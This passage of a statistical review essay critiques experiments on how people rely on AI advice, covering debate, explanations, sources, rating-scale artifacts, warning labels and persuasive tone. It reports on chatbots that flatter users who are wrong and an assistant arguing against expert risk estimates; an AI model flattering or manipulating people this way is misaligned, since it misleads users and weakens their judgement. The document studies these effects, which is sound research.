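In a shorter conference version, also called *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment as preliminary and summarize its results with only the two comparisons against the model. They again say they failed to find benefits, but a reader who has only the two p-values could still conclude that one group did better than the other.

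### A power analysis for a different comparison

The researchers had calculated that, for comparing people with the model, 192 participants would give 85% power to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. That test compares the average of all 192 participants with a fixed 75%. Comparing the two conditions instead involves two averages of about 96 people each, which doubles the standard error.

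With only four questions each, participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The experiment found a difference of 4 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. If that were the true effect, an experiment of this size would detect it 28% of the time. The smallest difference it could reliably detect was about 8 points. Detecting a 4-point difference with 80% power would take about 390 people per group.

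A benefit of 4 points would close two thirds of the gap between the unaided conversations and the model, which would matter to anyone who relies on people to check an AI's work. The experiment showed that people did not outperform the model, but it was too small to determine whether the arguments helped them.

### A single adviser that is wrong half the time

Debate, a method in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them, has done better in other experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) assigned 507 people to five conditions and asked each to judge one claim about little-known technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate about their claim and then judged it (p = 0.028). It went from 51.25% to 48.75% among those who heard from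 a single model arguing for one answer (p = 1.0). The researchers conclude that debate improves accuracy and a single adviser does not.

Here again, one result is significant and the other is not. Based on the percentages, the groups appear to have had 92 and 80 people. Their final accuracy differed by about 9 points, which is 1.2 times the standard error of 7.6. The changes in accuracy differed by about 19 points, but over half of that is because the debate group started 10 points lower. Carro and colleagues planned their sample to detect a medium-sized effect. With a single judgement from each person, a comparison of final accuracy in these two groups could reliably detect only a difference of about 21 points or more.

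The evidence is stronger in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Its 68 participants judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 sessions with a debate and 448 with a single adviser. They were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after hearing one adviser, a significant difference (p < 0.01). The advantage was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views on COVID-19 (p < 0.01) and 4.7 points among sceptics (p = 0.2). The difference between these two effects was not significant (p = 0.13), so the data do not establish that debate helps one group more.

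The larger benefit may reflect the comparison group more than the arguments. The adviser in the COVID-19 experiment argued for a side chosen at random, so it was wrong half the time, and deferring to it was a bad strategy. Recchia's participants had a model that was right 75% of the time. The COVID-19 results show how much this matters. People gave the right answer in 84% of sessions when the single adviser argued for it and in 37% when it argued against it. If those rates stayed the same with an adviser that was right three times in four, overall accuracy would be

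0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%,

slightly higher than after a debate. The rates might well change, because people may trust a better adviser more and because a model's natural errors are not random. Still, an advantage over an adviser that is wrong half the time does not show that debate would improve on an ordinary AI system that people have good reason to trust.

### Guidance for checking a long answer

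In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time, better pay and access to the internet. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban over several weeks. For each question, people gave a probability, read a long answer by GPT-4 and gave a second probability. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using other AI tools, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

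As guidance, one group also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. In one item, people had to translate "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the first suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of *klaku*, the word for crying in one of the two translations.

The guidance did not improve accuracy, which averaged 73% with it and 74% without (p = 0.19). This experiment gives much better evidence against a benefit than the first, despite having fewer participants. Each person answered 48 questions, so individual scores had a standard deviation of only about 5 points, compared with 20 before. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about 3 points or more, and the 95% interval for the effect of guidance runs from roughly 3 points worse to 1 point better. The result applies only to this guidance, which was mediocre. For the questions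 that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants' written comments partly support this reading. One person, quoted by Recchia and colleagues in the conference version, found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct.

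The experiment was not designed to test whether seeing the AI's answer first caused this rise. Everyone in the randomised groups saw it before searching, and everyone judged the same twelve wrong answers. Web searches may also turn up misleading material on the questions GPT-4 gets wrong. The researchers recruited ten more people who searched without any AI answer, and they too got 73% right. Two of them outscored all 106 people in the main experiment. But with only ten people, the 95% interval for their average runs from about 64% to 82%, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether the AI's answer helped or harmed.

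### Changes between the two waves

The researchers recruited people in two waves, as planned, but changed the experiment between them. In the first wave, 67 people earned a flat $17.50 per question and had to keep researching for the full 20 minutes. The 39 people in the second wave could also earn $15 for each correct answer, and could stop early if they thought more research would not help.

The guidance made accuracy significantly worse in the first wave (72% against 74%, p = 0.027) but not in the second (75% against 74%, p = 0.54). Crediting the bonus or the new instructions with removing the harm would again require evidence that the effect differed between the waves. With guidance, the final log-odds on the correct answer were 0.28 lower in the first wave and 0.05 higher in the second. These effects differ by 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.23, which gives a p-value of about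 0.15. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the researchers changed several things at once and did not assign people to waves at random. They acknowledge that the second wave may have been too small to detect the harm.

### What the preregistrations protected

Recchia and colleagues published their hypotheses and main analyses for both experiments in advance, so they could not later claim that they had been looking for the better result on the model's errors instead of overall accuracy, which the arguments did not significantly improve. They label the result on the model's errors exploratory. It would remain significant after correction for several dozen tests, but a new experiment should confirm it with more questions that the model gets wrong.

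The misleading pair of comparisons in the first experiment came from testing each group separately, which was part of the preregistered plan. Announcing a comparison in advance does not change which questions it can answer. Preregistration also did not ensure that the analysis would work. The intended model of accuracy failed to produce a result, so the researchers reported a simpler one that does not account for each person having answered four questions.

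The plan for the second experiment was narrower, with one main test for each of three hypotheses, but it did not include the changes in pay and instructions. The separate analyses of the two waves and the group without AI help were added later.

It also contained two analyses of how much people's log-odds on the correct answer had risen by the end. In the main analysis, they rose 0.17 less with guidance, which was not significant (p = 0.09). In a secondary analysis, they rose 0.16 less, which was significant (p = 0.010). The estimates are almost identical, but the standard error is about 0.09 in the main analysis and 0.06 in the secondary one. The secondary model allows people to start from different levels but not to improve by different amounts, so it treats one person's 48 changes as more independent than they are. The main analysis uses one score per person, so its non-significant result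 is more trustworthy.

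## Testing explanations within the same person

Each freelancer in Recchia and colleagues' study answered 48 questions but saw only one condition, so differences between people still added noise to the comparison. A within-subjects design removes much of that noise by showing each person all the conditions. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used one in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* to measure the separate effects of adding an explanation and a list of sources to a chatbot's answer.

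### Eight kinds of response

The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional chatbot. One question asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers had generated Theta's responses in advance with ChatGPT. The responses varied in whether the answer was right, whether it came with a paragraph of supporting facts, and whether it came with links to three web pages. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once. A computer randomised the order of the questions and the kind of response given to each. Participants did not find out whether their answers were right.

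| Theta's response | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Accuracy when right | Accuracy when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Without an explanation or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group of 50 had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible.

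The next table averages each effect over the responses with and without the other feature. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published averages as if all answers were independent. This makes them slightly too wide if people who agree with one answer tend to agree with others.

| Effect on agreement (percentage points) | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
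| Adding an explanation | +9 (4 to 14) | +7 (2 to 11) | 2 (−5 to 9) |
| Adding sources | +4 (−1 to 9) | −8 (−13 to −3) | 12 (5 to 19) |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Bansal and colleagues had seen the same pattern on two of their three tasks. There is no sign that the explanations made people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

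Kim and colleagues report a significant interaction between explanations and the correctness of Theta's answer (p < 0.001), but the outcome in that analysis is accuracy. When a question has two possible answers, anyone who agrees with a wrong answer is inaccurate, so an explanation that increases agreement with wrong answers lowers accuracy by the same amount. The interaction therefore adds the increase in agreement with correct answers to the increase in agreement with wrong ones, whereas a test of appropriate reliance would subtract the second from the first. The result confirms that people followed Theta more often when it gave explanations. For agreement, the researchers report no significant interaction with explanations.

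Sources helped people follow Theta more selectively. The researchers conclude that sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced reliance on wrong ones, but the evidence for the increase is much weaker, because the estimate is only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

It is less clear how the sources helped. People opened a link in only 26% of the cases when they had the option, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open them. But people chose whether to click, and those who check sources may be harder to mislead anyway. The links were also real and mostly accurate, unlike some that chatbots cite.

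Which presentation works best depends on how often the chatbot is right. Theta was right half the time, and at that rate people were most accurate with sources alone. If people agreed at the same rates with a chatbot that was right nine times out of ten, they would be 69% accurate with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both. Adding an explanation to the sources would improve accuracy if the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time. But people might agree at different rates if they noticed that the chatbot was better.

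### Contradictions that nobody assigned

Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta's response stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). Kim and colleagues suggest that designers could reduce overreliance by drawing users' attention to inconsistencies.

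However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, and the researchers did not decide which. The contradictions arose by themselves when ChatGPT wrote the text, as the paper acknowledges. The comparison is therefore between three questions and nine others, and people may have found the wrong answers to those three less believable from the start. Suppose agreement with wrong answers varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The averages of three questions and of nine others would then typically differ by about

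15 × √(1/3 + 1/9) = 10 points,

even if contradictions had no effect.

A better test would be to write a consistent and an inconsistent explanation for every question and assign them at random. Park and colleagues did something close to this with moral judgements, and contradictions clearly lowered trust in that experiment. Contradictions plausibly lowered reliance on Theta too, but the moral experiment is better evidence that people respond to them.

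### Why fewer people are enough

Suppose each of *n* people rates their trust in two systems, one that explains its advice and one that does not. The ratings of each system have a standard deviation of σ across people, and ρ is the correlation between a person's two ratings. The variance of the difference between the two ratings is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The term with ρ is what the design gains, because the subtraction removes a person's general habit of rating high or low. The standard error of the average difference is then

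σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/*n*).

With two separate groups of *n* people, it would be σ × √(2/*n*). To match that precision, the within-subjects experiment needs only (1 − ρ) times as many people as one of the groups, and the between-subjects experiment has two groups. So

total within = total between × (1 − ρ)/2.

Lakens (2016) gives the same formula and explains its two parts. The division by two is there because each person supplies two scores, and the factor (1 − ρ) accounts for how strongly those scores are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.5/2, or a quarter.

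| Correlation between a person's two scores | Share of the between-subjects sample needed | People needed to detect *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 390 |
| 0.3 | 35% | 273 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 195 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 78 |

A between-subjects experiment would need about 780 people to detect the same difference.

Part of this saving comes from asking each person to do twice as much, so a fairer comparison keeps the workload the same. Kim's participants could still have answered eight questions each, with half of them always seeing explanations and the other half never seeing them. The within-subjects version needs (1 − ρ)/(1 + 7ρ) times as many people as that design, where ρ is the correlation between any two answers by the same person. Single yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions probably correlate weakly. At a correlation of 0.1, the within-subjects version would need about half as many people,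 and at 0.3 it would need less than a quarter as many.

Even with this advantage, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more in agreement with wrong answers, and about 10 points or more in people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. It could easily have missed a 5-point effect of explanations on that ability.

Researchers who need separate groups can gain some precision by measuring everyone before and after the explanation, then comparing the changes. If each score has variance σ² and the two scores have correlation ρ, the variance of the change is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. Below that, subtracting the first score adds more noise than it removes, as Data Colada also notes. A regression that adjusts for the first score avoids this problem because it subtracts less of that score when the correlation is weaker.

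### Sixteen people per condition

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had studied similar questions with separate groups. They assigned 16 people to each of five conditions and asked all 80 to judge the truth of 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. ChatGPT's explanations included a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims. One group instead saw ChatGPT's arguments for both verdicts, much like the participants in Recchia's first experiment.

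| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

With 16 people per group, the smallest detectable difference is 3.96/√16, or about one standard deviation. On claims that ChatGPT got wrong, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, partly because each person saw only four or five such claims. The study could therefore reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more.

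The drop from 49% to 35% is smaller than that. Si and colleagues describe it as significant, but it is 1.7 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.10 in the usual two-sided test. Their reported p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction and so halve the p-value. If the true drop were 14 points, a study of this size would detect it about 40% of the time. The true drop might be much smaller. Detecting a 7-point drop, about the size of the effect in Kim's experiment, would have required around 170 people in each condition.

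When ChatGPT was wrong, participants who saw arguments for both sides were 21 points more accurate than those who saw a single explanation, and this difference is significant in a two-sided test (p ≈ 0.02). But they were also 14 points less accurate when ChatGPT was right. Since ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, the net effect would be a loss of about 6 points in overall accuracy, well below what the study could detect.

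Small groups are enough to detect very large differences. People took 2.5 minutes per claim with the Wikipedia passages and 1.0 minute with explanations, a difference of about five standard errors. The researchers also concluded that the two aids led to similar overall accuracy (73% and 74%). This conclusion is much less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 9 points.

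Si's baseline group saw neither the AI's verdict nor its explanation, so the study, unlike Kim's, cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the verdict.

### What one condition does to the next

Within-subjects designs need far fewer people, but researchers still use separate groups because seeing one condition can alter responses to another. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, describes three ways this can happen. The first is practice, since people get better at a task as they repeat it. The second is sensitisation. For example, workers whose room keeps getting brighter and darker will probably notice, guess that the experiment is about lighting, and respond to that guess. The third is carry-over, in which an earlier condition still has an effect when researchers measure a later one, as a drug may still be in the body when someone takes the next.

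The usual remedy is to vary the order, so that each condition comes first equally often. This balances out simple practice effects, but it does not correct for carry-over that is stronger in one direction than in the other. Suppose people rate a system 3.4 out of 5 for trust without explanations and 3.8 with them, a true difference of 0.4. People who begin with the plain version give exactly these ratings. People who begin with explanations also rate that version 3.8, but they come to see the system as competent and later rate the plain version 3.6. Their difference is 0.2, and the average over both orders is 0.3. If they were instead disappointed to lose the explanations and rated the plain version 3.2, their difference would be 0.6 and the average would be 0.5.

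Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first condition each person saw. In the example, that gives the correct 3.8 and 3.4. But this is a between-subjects comparison, and if a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, its standard error is twice that of the within-subjects comparison.

Kim's participants noticed what changed from one question to the next. In their comments, 28 wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it had no explanation, and 29 when it had no sources. One called the missing links "a red flag". Someone whose chatbot never gave links would have less reason to find their absence suspicious, so the experiment may overstate the effect of adding sources to every answer. Data Colada cautions that switching from separate groups to a within-subjects design can change the size of the effect itself, so a precise estimate from one design may not apply to the other.

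Contrast between conditions can make an experiment more realistic. Greenwald argues that a design should resemble the situation the researchers want to learn about. Newspaper readers see credible and less credible writers on the same page, so an experiment on credibility might be better if it showed each person both. Chatbot users can see a similar mix. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues in 2024, ChatGPT gave sources in 17 of 48 tasks when participants mostly did not ask for them. People who use such a system would notice missing sources in ordinary use too.

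### Explanations that always came last

A within-subjects experiment is harder to interpret if everyone sees the conditions in the same order. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a system that classifies pictures of skin lesions as melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or as harmless moles. It explains each diagnosis by naming features that dermatologists use and outlining them on the picture.

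The 116 clinicians who finished the study judged about 15 pictures in each of three phases. In the first, nearly all of them worked alone. In the second, they saw the AI's diagnosis. In the third, they saw the diagnosis with its explanation, after watching a video on how to interpret the explanations. The last two phases used the same pictures, and the phases were at least two weeks apart. For each picture, clinicians rated their trust in the AI's decision from 1 to 10. Chanda and colleagues report that trust rose by 17.52% from the second phase to the third and attribute the increase to the explanations.

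Because nobody saw the explanations first, anything else that changed between November and December could have produced the same rise. The clinicians had already used the AI once and were looking at the same pictures again, so some may have remembered the AI's diagnoses or their own. The video may also have made the system seem more impressive, regardless of what its explanations contained. The two-week gaps would weaken the clinicians' memories of particular pictures, but not their growing familiarity with the system.

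Reversing the order for half the clinicians would have helped, although those who read an explanation first might recall it when they later saw the picture without one. Adding a control group that received plain AI advice in both phases would avoid this problem. The effect of the explanations would then be the rise in the explanation group minus the rise in the control group. With the same total number of clinicians, this comparison has twice the standard error of the original, so matching the original's precision would take about 460 clinicians instead of 116.

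The test of trust also treated every rating as independent. The paper gives the sample size as 1,714 images, but the study used only 196 different images. The 1,714 are pairs of ratings by 116 people, about 15 pairs from each. If changes in trust from the same clinician have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,714 pairs carry about as much information as 330 independent ones, and the published interval of 14 to 22% should be about 9 to 26%. The wider interval still excludes zero, so this mistake alone does not explain the result. The researchers did use one score per clinician when they tested accuracy and agreement. Accuracy hardly changed (72.3% and 73.2%, p = 0.34). Agreement with the AI rose by 2.4 points (p = 0.009), and agreement with its mistakes rose by 4.8 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 10.9.

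The figure of 17.52% also overstates the rise in trust. Trust averaged about 6.7 on a ten-point scale in the second phase. The published averages for the third phase are inconsistent. Splitting the pictures by the AI's confidence gives about 6.95, while the averages split by whether the clinician agreed with the AI imply about 7.2. The rise was therefore between a quarter and half a point, or between 3 and 7%.

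The larger percentage probably comes from calculating the percentage change for each rating and averaging the results. If one clinician's rating goes from 4 to 8, it rises by 100%, and if another's goes from 8 to 4, it falls by 50%. The average is a rise of 25%, although total trust is unchanged. This average is usually above zero even when ratings fluctuate with no overall rise, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence that trust rose.

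### Is 9 larger than 221?

Using separate groups avoids carry-over, but their ratings may not be comparable, however large the samples, because each group may judge against a different standard. In 1999, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group to rate how large the number 9 was and another to rate 221, on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). The average rating was higher for 9. Birnbaum argued that each number brings its own standard of comparison to mind, so people judged 9 as large for a single-digit number and 221 as small for a three-digit number.

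Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, traced the result to a simpler cause. People were using numbers to rate numbers, and they could read the instruction "10 = very very large" as a statement about the number 10 itself. In the first experiment, 444 people rated 9 or 221 on either the original scale or a slider without numbers. A second experiment, with 396 people, replaced the slider with a scale from 1 to 1,000.

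| Response scale | Average rating of 9 | Average rating of 221 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10, first experiment | 6.10 | 4.51 |
| Slider (recorded as 1 to 10) | 2.61 | 3.79 |
| 1 to 10, second experiment | 6.03 | 4.31 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 29 | 218 |

Birnbaum's result appeared both times on his original scale and reversed on the other two scales. More than half of the people who rated the number 9 on the original scale answered "9", and more than half of those who rated the number 221 on the longer scale answered "221".

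This explains the famous example, but Leong and colleagues still agree with Birnbaum's general warning. Using the slider, they found two other cases in which comparing ratings from separate groups gives a false result. Size ratings were higher for −2 than for 2 (2.37 against 1.58, *d* = 0.68), presumably because a negative number makes people think of other negative numbers. They were also higher for 9 than for 009 (2.43 against 1.94, *d* = 0.30, p = 0.024), presumably because the zeros make people think of a range up to 999.

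The comparison of 9 with 009 closely resembles an experiment on framing. Only the presentation differs, yet the ratings differ by 0.3 standard deviations, which is more than many of the effects researchers expect explanations to have on trust. This difference does not show that adding zeros changes how large people believe the number is. Trust ratings could mislead in the same way. A chatbot that gives a bare answer might remind people of a search box, while one that explains its reasons might remind them of a human expert. The second group could trust the chatbot more than the first group does and still rate it no higher, because they compare it with a more demanding standard.

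Nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether this has happened. Leong and colleagues point out that the shift in standards seemed plausible for 9 and 221 too, until someone tested it. Adding participants would only make a misleading difference more statistically significant. The comparison of −2 with 2 had 527 participants and a p-value below 0.001.

The mix-up over the scale is less likely to affect most trust ratings, because items such as "The system is dependable" contain no number to copy. It could matter in experiments where participants read how accurate the system is. Someone who reads that a system is 75% accurate and then rates their trust from 0 to 100 may well write 75. A scale with verbal labels would avoid this.

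Researchers could check whether standards have shifted by asking every group to rate the same second system after the first, such as a familiar weather app. If the group that saw explanations rates the app lower than the other group does, it is probably applying a stricter standard. Researchers could also run a small within-subjects version alongside the main experiment. The two designs have different weaknesses, so a result that appears in both is more convincing than one from either alone. A 2026 meta-analysis of experiments on presentation excluded within-subjects studies, so its results cannot show how often the two designs agree.

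This objection applies much less to measures of behaviour. If a group agrees with 83% of a chatbot's wrong answers, that percentage does not depend on what its members think makes a system trustworthy. Readers can therefore accept a difference in agreement or accuracy between separate groups more readily than a difference in trust ratings, if the groups are large enough to measure it.

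## Describing the AI differently: labels, warnings and warmth

Unlike explanations and sources, which add something to an answer, framing changes only the system's description or tone. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, tested an extreme form of framing. The 310 participants spent about half an hour with a chatbot for mental health support and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, one group read that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about their well-being, and a third that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them. About half of each group talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The others talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules.

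The 160 people who used the GPT-3 version rated how far they agreed that it was trustworthy, from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | No motives | Manipulative | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the description people read | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| By the motive people perceived | 4.37 | 2.38 | 5.17 |

Only the first row shows the effect of the descriptions, because it compares groups that the researchers assigned at random. The gap between "caring" and "manipulative" is about 0.8 standard deviations and four standard errors, so groups of about 53 were large enough to detect it. The gap in the second row is twice as large, but people sorted themselves into those groups by the motive they perceived. Zewe, in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, reports that fewer than half of the people who read that the chatbot was manipulative believed it. Someone who had a bad conversation may have distrusted the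 chatbot first and then decided that it was manipulative. The paper's abstract leads with the comparison by perceived motive.

With ELIZA, the descriptions made no detectable difference. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report average trust of 1.8 to 2.0 in all three groups (p = 0.78). The effect of reading that the chatbot was "caring" instead of "manipulative" differs between the two chatbots by about 3.5 standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But people rated ELIZA so close to the bottom of the scale that a negative description could hardly lower its score.

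No company is likely to describe its own chatbot as manipulative. More realistic labels have smaller effects, and measuring those takes far more people.

### A warning above a flattering chatbot

Language models often agree with and praise users who are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. On seven-point scales, flattery raised people's belief that they had been in the right by 1.03 points and lowered their intention to repair the conflict by 0.49 points. People also trusted the flattering chatbot more.

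Some legislative proposals in the US would deal with harms like these through labels. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether labels work. All of their participants discussed a conflict with the same flattering chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Only a banner above the chat differed:

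- One group saw no banner.
- Another read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A third read that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The last group read the same warning, plus a sentence about the harm this does to relationships and well-being.

The researchers planned for 700 people per group, which gives 80% power to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations from the group without a banner. After exclusions, 2,610 people remained, or about 650 per group, which raises the smallest difference detectable at that power to 0.155.

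Both warnings lowered trust. The questionnaire measured moral trust (in qualities such as honesty) separately from performance trust (in competence). The table gives differences from the group without a banner, in standard deviations.

| | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
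| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | −0.15 | −0.11 |

The effects are small. At a difference of 0.18, a randomly chosen person who saw no banner has about a 55% chance of trusting the chatbot more than a randomly chosen person who saw the warning. The evidence is strongest for moral trust, where both effects are about three standard errors from zero. The effects of 0.11 barely reach significance. For the longer warning, the published p-values for these effects are about 0.01, but groups of 650 should give about 0.05. The researchers also tested three banners on six perceptions, so one or two of the weaker results could be chance. But they all point the same way, which would be unlikely if the warnings had no effect.

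The basic label had no detectable effect on any perception, with every estimate smaller than 0.08. Participants probably already knew they were talking to an AI. A label can matter more when it tells people something new. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 142 people answers to health questions, labelled as written by either a human professional or an AI. People trusted the answers more under the human label, regardless of who had written them. Each person saw both labels, which may have drawn attention to the difference.

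The researchers compared each banner with no banner, but not with the other banners, so we can't conclude that a warning lowers trust and a basic label does not. If the basic label lowered moral trust by almost 0.08, the warning about flattery would have lowered it by only 0.10 more, which is 1.8 standard errors.

### What the warnings did to people's judgement of the conflict

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the chatbot's influence with two outcomes. One was a question about whether the participant had been in the right or the wrong. The other was the average response to three statements about repairing the conflict, such as "I should apologize for what happened." The researchers treat these as behavioural outcomes, but both are judgements and intentions, and nobody checked whether anyone apologised.

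None of the banners had a significant effect on either outcome. The researchers counted a result as support for the prediction of no meaningful benefit only if its 95% confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. In the table, a positive number means people felt less in the right or were more willing to repair the conflict.

| Outcome | Banner | Improvement (*d*) | 95% interval | Meets the rule? |
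|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | AI label | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.15 | On the boundary |
| | Flattery | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.19 | No |
| | Flattery and harms | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | No |
| Intent to repair | AI label | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 | Yes |
| | Flattery | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.17 | No |
| | Flattery and harms | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.09 | Yes |

Two of the six results clearly meet the rule, three do not, and one is on the boundary after rounding. The boundary result would pass an ordinary equivalence test, which is slightly less strict, but the results for both warnings on the measure of feeling in the right would still fail. The study therefore supports neither a benefit nor the absence of one on that measure.

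On average, the two warnings made people feel less in the right than no banner did, by about 0.085 standard deviations (interval −0.01 to 0.18, p ≈ 0.08). The researchers did not plan this comparison, and it is not evidence that warnings work, but the data are far from ruling out a small benefit.

Even a useless banner would often fail the rule. With 650 people per group, a banner with no effect would have a 77% chance of passing on any one outcome. A banner with a true benefit of 0.05, too small to matter under the rule, would have about a 44% chance. A study would need about 1,570 people per group for that second banner to pass 80% of the time.

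The limit of 0.15 can also be compared with the effect of flattery itself. The intervals that Cheng and colleagues published imply that flattery raised people's sense of being in the right by about 0.63 standard deviations and lowered their intent to repair by about 0.26. An improvement of 0.15 would therefore undo about a quarter of the first effect but more than half of the second. The basic label meets the rule on intent to repair, yet its interval includes the possibility that it undoes about half of flattery's effect on that outcome.

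The comparison is more informative for people's sense of being in the right. The value most favourable to the warnings in any of the intervals is 0.20, about a third of flattery's effect. The two numbers come from different experiments, because Ibrahim and colleagues had no group with an unflattering chatbot. But the chatbots and questions were similar, so it is reasonable to conclude that a banner leaves most of this effect in place and that lawmakers can't rely on a warning to solve the problem. The broader claim in the paper's title, that warnings do not shift the AI's influence, goes further than the data.

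Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for. Neither warning detectably changed this feeling. The estimated effects were 0.07 or smaller, but their intervals extend about 0.11 either way, so they do not rule out a change as large as the one in moral trust. The experiment did not vary this feeling separately, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

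### Warmth and personal references

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) changed how the AI assistant wrote instead of adding a banner. Participants read about a fictional city's plan to build a flood barrier. Experts had recommended a budget that set money aside for the project's risks, leaving less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned the assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

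The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. In the warm version, it praised people's questions ("Great question") and added emojis. In the personalised version, it explained the arguments with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies. The four groups, of 100 to 103 people each, got warmth, personalisation, both or neither.

| Assistant | Emotional trust (1–7) | Competent trust (1–7) | Fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approval to rejection |
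|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.60 | 5.09 | 11.5 | 40% |
| Neutral, personalised | 4.44 | 4.80 | 4.4 | 38% |
| Warm | 4.56 | 4.87 | 4.0 | 41% |
| Warm, personalised | 4.47 | 4.79 | 8.2 | 44% |

Emotional trust covered how secure and comfortable people felt relying on the assistant, and competent trust covered whether they thought it honest and unbiased. Neither differed significantly between the groups. The smallest detectable difference is 0.39 standard deviations between two groups, or 0.28 between everyone who had a warm assistant and everyone who had a neutral one. The second comparison limits the effect of warmth on emotional trust to about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. But this experiment would detect a 0.18 change in trust from warmth, equal to the largest effect of the warnings about flattery, less than half of the time.

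In each group, 38 to 44% of people approved the budget at first and rejected it after the conversation. These are percentages of everyone in the group, including people who rejected the budget from the start. Among the 291 people who first approved it, 57% changed their minds, compared with 9.5% of those who first rejected it. The arguments therefore probably persuaded many people.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that users are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The design cannot show this, because the assistant always spoke last and nobody read the same counterarguments from a person or a leaflet. The study also had no group that simply answered the questions twice.

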